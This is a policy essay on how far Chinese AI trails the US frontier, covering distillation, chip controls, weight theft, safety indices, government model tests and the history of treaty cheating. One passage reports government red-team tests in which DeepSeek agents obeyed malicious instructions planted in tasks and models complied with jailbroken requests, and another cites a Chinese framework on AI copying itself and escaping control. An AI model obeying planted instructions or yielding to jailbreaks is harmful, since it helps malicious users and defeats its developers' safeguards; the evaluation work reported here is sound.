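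All the estimates in months depend on public release dates. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months and puts the true gap at nine. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, forecasts that new limits on renting chips and on distillation will widen the gap between released models to as much as nine months. The latest measurement it cites, Epoch's comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, found a gap of six to seven months.

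These figures measure how long ago American companies reached the level Chinese companies are at now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China would take to reach today's American level. Anyone planning a slowdown needs the forward-looking gap, a forecast that depends on chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research. The two gaps are equal only if Chinese companies make the same progress as quickly as American companies did. With fewer chips and less to copy, they would probably take longer.

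### How much of the gap copying explains

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which China would be expected to trail. The estimate is based on the few published experiments, including those DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. A gain of that size is equivalent to about two doublings of compute, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

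Distillation experiments show that copying works, but not how many months a company near the frontier gains from it. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. A large Chinese model has less to gain from copying an American one that is six months ahead, because the gap between the two is smaller.

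As with Parrack's figures, a lower compute ratio would leave less for distillation to explain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which estimated that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 per cent, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Under the institute's scaling, that ratio implies a US lead of about eight months, though the institute's comparison between companies is probably a better guide than national totals.

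According to Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. That is close to the institute's result. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because followers also buy training data more cheaply and pick up methods that others have already tested.

Researchers can't yet directly measure how much copied data helps Chinese models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American national security think tank CNAS, explains that they would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. That could be because coding skills are easier to copy, or because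 Chinese companies use their limited compute for what customers pay for.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that copying matters so much. He works at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models. He says developers mostly use copied data to give a model a start, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. He thinks Chinese companies could get the same data by paying Chinese experts to write it, and that they copy because it is cheaper and less trouble.

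CNAS gives two reasons to think the gains extend to reinforcement learning. A model that starts out more capable solves more of the practice problems, so it can learn from harder ones. Developers can also use an American model to grade the attempts. Grading a sum is easy, but judging whether a model has correctly translated an entire program into another language takes a very capable grader, and a company without one would learn more slowly. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks the benefit varies by skill and is largest where a company has not yet built its own training process.

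Copying can't account for all of China's progress. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan also pointed to the methods Chinese companies have published and to the country's research talent. An essay by Epoch AI gives three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: invent better methods faster than its richer rivals, replicate their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could put it ahead, so Chinese companies that rely mainly on the other two would slow down as they caught up.

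### Chips

According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Some of these chips arrive legally. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. The AI companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards, which fall just under the limits in the export rules.

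Other chips are smuggled. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. In another case, smugglers who moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement seems to reduce smuggling. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

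Renting chips is the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. American law restricted the sale of chips but not the sale of time on them, so Tencent could rent from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance could use a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

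On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing power. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a restricted company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It also applies to a data centre that trains a model for a restricted company and hands over the result. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

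The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch's estimates of training compute help show what a company could do with that many chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second at peak speed.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s at peak speed |
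|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | about 9 weeks |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | about 8 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | almost 3 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 20 years |

Epoch calls the last three estimates speculative, and all the times would be longer because chips run well below peak speed in real training. Even so, a company that rented just under the limit could probably train a model like the best Chinese ones of late 2025 within several months, but not one like the largest American ones. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might also rent below it in several unconnected places. That would give it more chips for experiments and for serving customers, but not for a single large training run.

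The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, and had backed a bill in Congress to give it the power to regulate such sales. Early signs suggest the rule is having an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, by late November Reuters had reported that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had fewer chips, and Bloomberg had reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. But the 90 days had barely begun, so operators may have been reacting more to the risk of penalties than to the rule itself.

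China can't yet replace these chips with its own. The Netherlands and the United States have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines since 2019, and Chinese factories can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips for 2026 used Chinese-made memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs at most 2 quadrillion calculations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips anyway. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. The added cost is a heavy burden for China's AI industry, whose six leading companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

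An American slowdown would not reduce China's supply of chips, and might add to the pressure to sell there. Chipmakers currently have plenty of other customers. Amazon, for example, expects to have too little computing power to meet demand in both 2026 and 2027. China's access to chips therefore depends on export controls, whether or not anyone slows down.

### Distillation

Chinese companies can train their own models on an American model's answers. According to CNAS, they can also use the American model to write practice problems and remove errors from training data. Its chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering, are especially valuable because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the result. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools for this. American companies object when competitors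 distil their models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them. While MiniMax was collecting exchanges, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, CNAS reports. Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for the comparable stage of R1's training.

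Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers, attributing 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone. Hindustan Times puts the total for five Chinese companies at more than 180 million in five months. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw the practice. China denies the accusations, according to the Associated Press, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft. The dispute is mostly about whether the copying is legitimate, which doesn't affect how many months it saves.

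Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. Anthropic's measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

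These defences have gaps, as Anthropic expects. ChinaTalk reports that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. Claude's actions also remain visible when it writes software, because the customer's computer edits the files and runs the tests. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the results automatically, without seeing any reasoning. Resellers known as transfer stations offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data.

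American companies can't always see when their models are being distilled, either. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share their conversations with model developers. CNAS points out that if a company spread its questions over several cloud providers, each would see only part of the pattern. Once one Chinese company has succeeded, others can distil its model.

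Not everyone in China thinks distillation is a good strategy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the reason was that copying Claude would let ByteDance catch up with it but never really pass it. ByteDance also has far more money than a start-up like Moonshot, so it can better afford to do without distillation.

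An American slowdown would eventually make distillation less useful to China. Chinese equivalents usually appear four to six months after a new American model, so Chinese companies would keep learning from existing models for about that long and then run short of new material. If American companies slowed development but kept releasing models, Chinese companies could still distill the new models, but those models would improve more slowly.

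### Theft, published research and staff

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, rather than the imperfect imitation that distillation produces, so theft could close the whole gap in a day. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that leading AI companies are not on track to secure their weights against a state and would probably need help to do so. CNAS lists industrial espionage as one of China's three main ways around export controls, along with distillation and acquiring chips. CNAS can count the messages used in distillation and prosecutors can count servers, but a successful theft may leave nothing that outsiders can measure.

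A stolen model is most useful to a country with the chips to run it at scale and improve on it, which limits what China would gain from theft. A stolen copy would be a generation old within months if American companies kept going at full speed, but would match their best model for longer if they had slowed down. Restraint would not slow theft, and would make each stolen model more valuable unless companies used the time to improve their security, as Parrack proposes.

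Stealing secrets about methods is different because an idea can be useful even to someone with few chips. Many ideas also spread without theft, and ChinaTalk mentions blog posts about promising techniques and conversations at parties in San Francisco. When a paper shows that a method works, a follower saves the compute it would have spent on methods that fail.

Ideas also travel from China to America. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a method that reduces the memory a model uses, and American companies can use it too. Epoch's essay points out that a shared method helps a poorer company catch up only if it helps that company more than its richer rivals. In ChinaTalk's view, some Chinese inventions are very good, but American ones far outnumber them. DeepSeek's decision to build large language models was itself partly a response to an American product. According to a source who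 spoke to AI Under Heaven, the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT convinced its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

Followers can also buy training materials that leaders have already used. Developers pay high prices for new reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on, and suppliers often resell them to others months later. If the later price is a tenth of the original, as in ChinaTalk's example, a follower could get the same training for much less and spend the savings on something else. Resale is easier to prevent than distillation because suppliers could agree not to resell, but they would want payment for the lost sales.

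More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China, and a growing share stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. As Qian's figures showed, most of those who went to American institutions have stayed, so returnees probably account for only a small part of China's progress. Researchers who never left account for more of it, and an American slowdown would not affect them.

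A slowdown would give Chinese companies fewer new ideas and less cheap second-hand data, because American companies running fewer experiments would discover and publish less. The effect would be gradual and hard to measure, and it would depend on what American researchers did instead. If they moved to safety work, Chinese companies would have more safety research to copy and less research that made their models more capable.

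Through these channels, a slowdown would probably affect Chinese companies, but only after several months. The effect would be partial because their chips would still work and their own researchers would still invent things. A larger risk for anyone counting on this effect is that Chinese models may start to improve themselves. According to CNAS, MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If such help became substantial, Chinese companies could make progress without a leader to follow, though they would still need chips.

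### What the Chinese military does with AI

China's military buys models from ordinary Chinese AI companies. Anthropic's paper on 2028 reports that the military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. According to CNAS, Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Anthropic and CNAS both want tighter controls on China. Procurement records can show that a unit bought a system, but not that it worked.

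The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found evidence that China's military and police use models that Chinese developers built partly by distilling Western ones. It warns that such models may lack the safeguards of the originals. American companies may therefore have contributed to Chinese military systems without selling to the military.

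Most of these uses don't require a frontier model. A propaganda unit that wants more posts in convincing Taiwanese Mandarin can do a lot with a six-month-old model, and its results probably depend more on its data and staff than on the model. An American slowdown would hardly affect it. Frontier models matter more for cyberattacks, because a model that finds weaknesses other models miss can give an attacker access that nobody else has. CNAS expects Chinese models that match Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5 to make intrusions faster and harder to detect, including those by Volt Typhoon, the hacking group that prepared footholds in American infrastructure. China would reach that level later if it had less to copy, but 80,000 Hours expects it to get there within months anyway.

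China's government has the same fear about American models. In September 2026 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software, the Associated Press reported.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The relevant gap for these three states is between the frontier and the best model they can obtain. They can download a leading Chinese open-weight model the day it comes out, which by Epoch's figures would put them only four to six months behind the best closed models. They would still need chips to run it and people to adapt it. Running a model for a few hundred hackers or propagandists takes far fewer chips than training one, so export controls that stop these states from building a frontier model may not stop them from using one.

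The American rule on renting chips also applies to them, since it restricts China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. But its limit of about 750 H100s constrains a government that wants to run a downloaded model much less than a company that wants to train its own, and the rule doesn't cover downloads.

China could do more to widen the gap for Russia, Iran and North Korea by keeping its best models closed. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are already moving in that direction, and Alibaba has released its larger Qwen 4 model only as an online service. Beijing or the companies could refuse service to foreign users or charge them, which they can't do with weights that anyone can copy. The three countries would then have to negotiate for access, steal the weights or make do with older models.

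An American slowdown would affect these three states indirectly. If Chinese companies had less to copy, they would release better models less often, and anyone who depended on those models would progress more slowly. But the three states would keep the models they already had, and they would gain time to adapt them while the best models elsewhere improved more slowly.

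## Whether authoritarian governments keep safety commitments less

People who say that rivals will not restrain themselves, whatever they promise, may mean that authoritarian governments take AI safety less seriously or that they break treaties more often. A government could be careless about AI and still keep a treaty, or take the danger seriously and cheat anyway. China has not signed any agreement limiting frontier AI, so its current conduct shows only how it behaves without one. The evidence on whether authoritarian governments break their promises more often comes from older treaties, mostly about weapons.

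### What the developers publish

Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They used public documents and a survey to judge 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and whistleblower protection. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the July scores with those in the December 2025 index.

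| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 |

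The American companies' scores average 1.78 and the Chinese companies' average 0.74. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company would do about them. All three got an F for risk assessment. But xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, and Mistral, from a democracy with strict AI laws, came last.

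The index measures disclosure better than it measures conduct. The graders could not check what companies said, and Chinese companies tell their regulators things they don't publish. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the survey.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments, though compliance was patchy everywhere. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance, according to the state-run China Daily, but DeepSeek did not join the second round. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published both a framework and test results.

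Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese companies generally treat safety as regulatory compliance and do little safety research of their own. Several people its researchers met in China blamed American chip controls, which leave less compute for testing. The controls may be part of the reason, but publishing a safety framework takes almost no compute.

The Future of Life Institute reports that four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors as the reason. Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Counting broken promises would therefore make a Chinese company that never promised to pause look better than Anthropic, which still does far more testing.

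### What happens when governments test the models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also reported that agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks by the testers.

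Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in political terms, as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The developer Eric Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had not tested older American models for comparison, and that OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was also easy to jailbreak. He attributed DeepSeek's result to lower spending on safety training. If he is right, the gap reflects resources and priorities more than bad intent, but a malicious user gets the same help either way.

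Later results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack it. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on the software behind the Chrome browser. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

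CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers but tested the American ones with their developers' extra filters switched on. This is a fair test of what an attacker can get, since anyone can run downloaded weights without filters, but a less fair test of how carefully Z.ai trained its model, because Z.ai's own online service might block more. CAISI also points out that people can strip safeguards out of any open-weight model, so publishing the weights matters more than how often the model refuses.

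In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking, and its safeguards blocked none of its attempts at the offensive tasks. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability.

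Some Chinese companies have begun to limit the cyber risks of their models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. In October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reported that Kimi was curbing offensive hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a different trend, in which Chinese companies make their open models better at cyber tasks while some American companies slow their releases. Both accounts can be accurate, since Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking skills and then waited to publish its weights.

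### What Chinese law requires before release

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does at the federal level, but most of the rules concern what a model may say. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in 2024. The company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and test the model on a random sample of at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the committee's list of risks.

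The measures do not require tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. They also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They would therefore not cover an in-house model that helps build its successor, which is the case that worries Amodei most.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it to cover political stability as well as technical faults. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that important parts of the official view of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Passing a Chinese safety assessment therefore shows little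 about the dangers a treaty on frontier AI would address.

Beijing does discuss the risk of losing control of AI, mostly in non-binding documents. A 2024 framework described a future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. The framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks the risk is not close.

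Binding rules are starting to appear in China. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by AI agents, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to a Reuters story in The Standard (2026). Enforcement may be weak, though. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research that found enforcement by China's AI regulators "selective and uneven", with campaigns that follow state or party orders. The essay also offers civil nuclear power as a counterexample, which China regulates well by most accounts, with reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

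The US government has fewer rules on AI than the Chinese government and acts unpredictably. Compliance with its June 2026 order on testing models for cyber risks is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend one of Anthropic's models within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. Neither US nor Chinese law currently requires companies to prove that a frontier model is safe before they build it.

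### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence that an authoritarian state will sign a ban and cheat. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

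The Soviet Union expanded its offensive biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, whereas the United States had ended its own in 1969. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes and factories that did real pharmaceutical work and also developed weapons. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). They worked on diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox, and tried to make some of the bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

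In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention the next year, but some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. Meselson could not investigate on site until 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

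The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed to further visits that year but never opened its main military biological laboratories, and the US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme.

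Mutual suspicion seems to have helped keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found them closed. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American counter-intelligence had earlier fed Moscow false evidence of a secret American programme. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they would also have exposed Biopreparat, so the Soviet leadership had reason to reject them.

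This history also weakens the hope that fear of a shared catastrophe will make governments keep their commitments. Soviet scientists made weapons from smallpox, which could have spread back to their own country, and the leadership continued the biological weapons programme after the Sverdlovsk accident killed Soviet citizens. The officials who ran the programme apparently thought they could control the danger, and a government running a secret AI project would probably think the same.

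### Iraq and Syria

Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked only the nuclear material and sites that a government had declared. Iraq passed those checks while secretly working to enrich uranium, partly at the complex the inspectors visited. Outsiders found out how much it had done only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed stronger inspection rules, which members can choose to accept.

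Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. The inspections had removed most of the stockpile, but the government was fighting for survival and had kept or remade enough for these attacks.

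### Personal rulers and party rule

Authoritarian states differ in who can block the ruler's decisions. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships, in which one person controls appointments and the security forces, were substantially more likely than other regimes to try to get nuclear weapons. Such rulers fear being overthrown, see the bomb as protection, and face few officials who could stop them. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya fit the pattern.

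Way and Weeks measured which countries sought the bomb, though, and countries outside the NPT could do that without breaking a promise. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu came closer to measuring compliance in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join the NPT, so simply comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look more effective than it is. After correcting for this, Fuhrmann and Lupu still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb.

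Mark Bell was more sceptical in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, published the same year. He tested many of the causes that scholars had proposed and found that most did little to predict which countries would seek nuclear weapons. Fewer than 20 countries have seriously tried, so a few doubtful cases can change a statistical result. The finding about personalist rulers is plausible, but it is not enough to estimate how likely a particular government is to cheat.

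Scholars usually class China as a party-run autocracy, in which a ruling party's institutions constrain the leader. Xi Jinping has moved it towards personal rule, most visibly by abolishing the limit on presidential terms in 2018. By Way and Weeks's reasoning, this makes China riskier than it was twenty years ago. But the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev was also party-run, and it cheated on a far larger scale than Iraq. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Unclear Physics* (2016) that Iraq and Libya failed to build the bomb partly because their rulers had weakened the institutions needed to manage such a project. A party-run state may be less inclined to start a secret programme, but it is much more capable of completing one.

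China's record is mixed. Three years after China joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for enriching uranium. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, but the two governments did not agree on a way to check. Security companies saw such attacks fall, though the fall had begun earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

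China's conduct was better where outsiders could measure it. The Montreal Protocol bans CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new emissions, and Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. The emissions probably came from factories breaking Chinese law. Beijing cracked down, and emissions fell back within about two years. Even if Xi meant to keep an AI agreement, it could fail in the same way if a Chinese company broke the limits and local officials ignored it.

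### Treaties that authoritarian states kept and democracies left

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. Russia later destroyed its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under international inspection, although the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, showed that it had kept some. Dozens of other authoritarian governments have belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades without any sign of a nuclear weapons programme.

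Democracies more often withdraw from agreements openly. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Five European democracies, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the ban on anti-personnel landmines. These withdrawals were legal, and other members could prepare for them. But notice may be of little use for AI, because the six months required by the missile-defence treaty is almost as long as the American lead over China.

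Democracies have also cheated secretly, though on a much smaller scale as far as anyone knows. In 1975 a US Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Richard Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. South Korean scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA, and their government disclosed it four years later. Committees, journalists and courts give outsiders more ways to learn of violations in a democracy, so democratic cheating should be overrepresented among the known cases. It is still rare among them, which suggests that democracies do cheat less.

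### Which of these predicts cheating best

The countries known to have joined the NPT and then secretly worked towards a bomb, such as Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran, were all authoritarian. Regime type therefore helps to predict who will cheat. But most authoritarian members did not cheat, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them will do. The weapon's value to each country explains some of the difference. Iraq and Iran had fought each other, North Korea feared the United States, and most other members had no comparable use for a bomb.

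In the late 1980s, the same Soviet government that let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles was running a biological weapons program, Biopreparat, in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors. Both kinds of weapon mattered to it. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, and according to Washington, Russia was testing a banned missile before the end of that decade. In these cases, compliance corresponded more closely to verification than to regime type.

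Inspections may not have caused all of the difference in compliance, because governments are more willing to accept inspectors for treaties they already intend to keep. Soviet leaders refused inspections on their territory for decades and accepted them only when Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race. Regime type also affects verification, since a closed state has more to hide from inspectors and fewer people who can safely report a violation.

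An unverified promise from Beijing to limit frontier AI would therefore be worth little, especially if Chinese leaders came to think AI would determine who dominates the next century. The Soviet Union cheated to get biological weapons, even though they never offered that much power. The same record gives Beijing good reason to doubt an unverified promise from Washington, mainly because a later president could openly abandon it.

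## What armed groups can do with AI and how they get it

Armed groups use AI models that other people have built, so their effect on restraint depends on how easily they can get those models and how much more harm they can do with them.

### Why armed groups don't build their own

A company with about 750 H100 chips would need several months to train a model comparable to the best Chinese models of late 2025. An armed group that tried would have to buy restricted chips, power them, hide the building from police and air forces, and hire engineers whom AI companies pay very well. Its model would be worse than the ones it could download for free.

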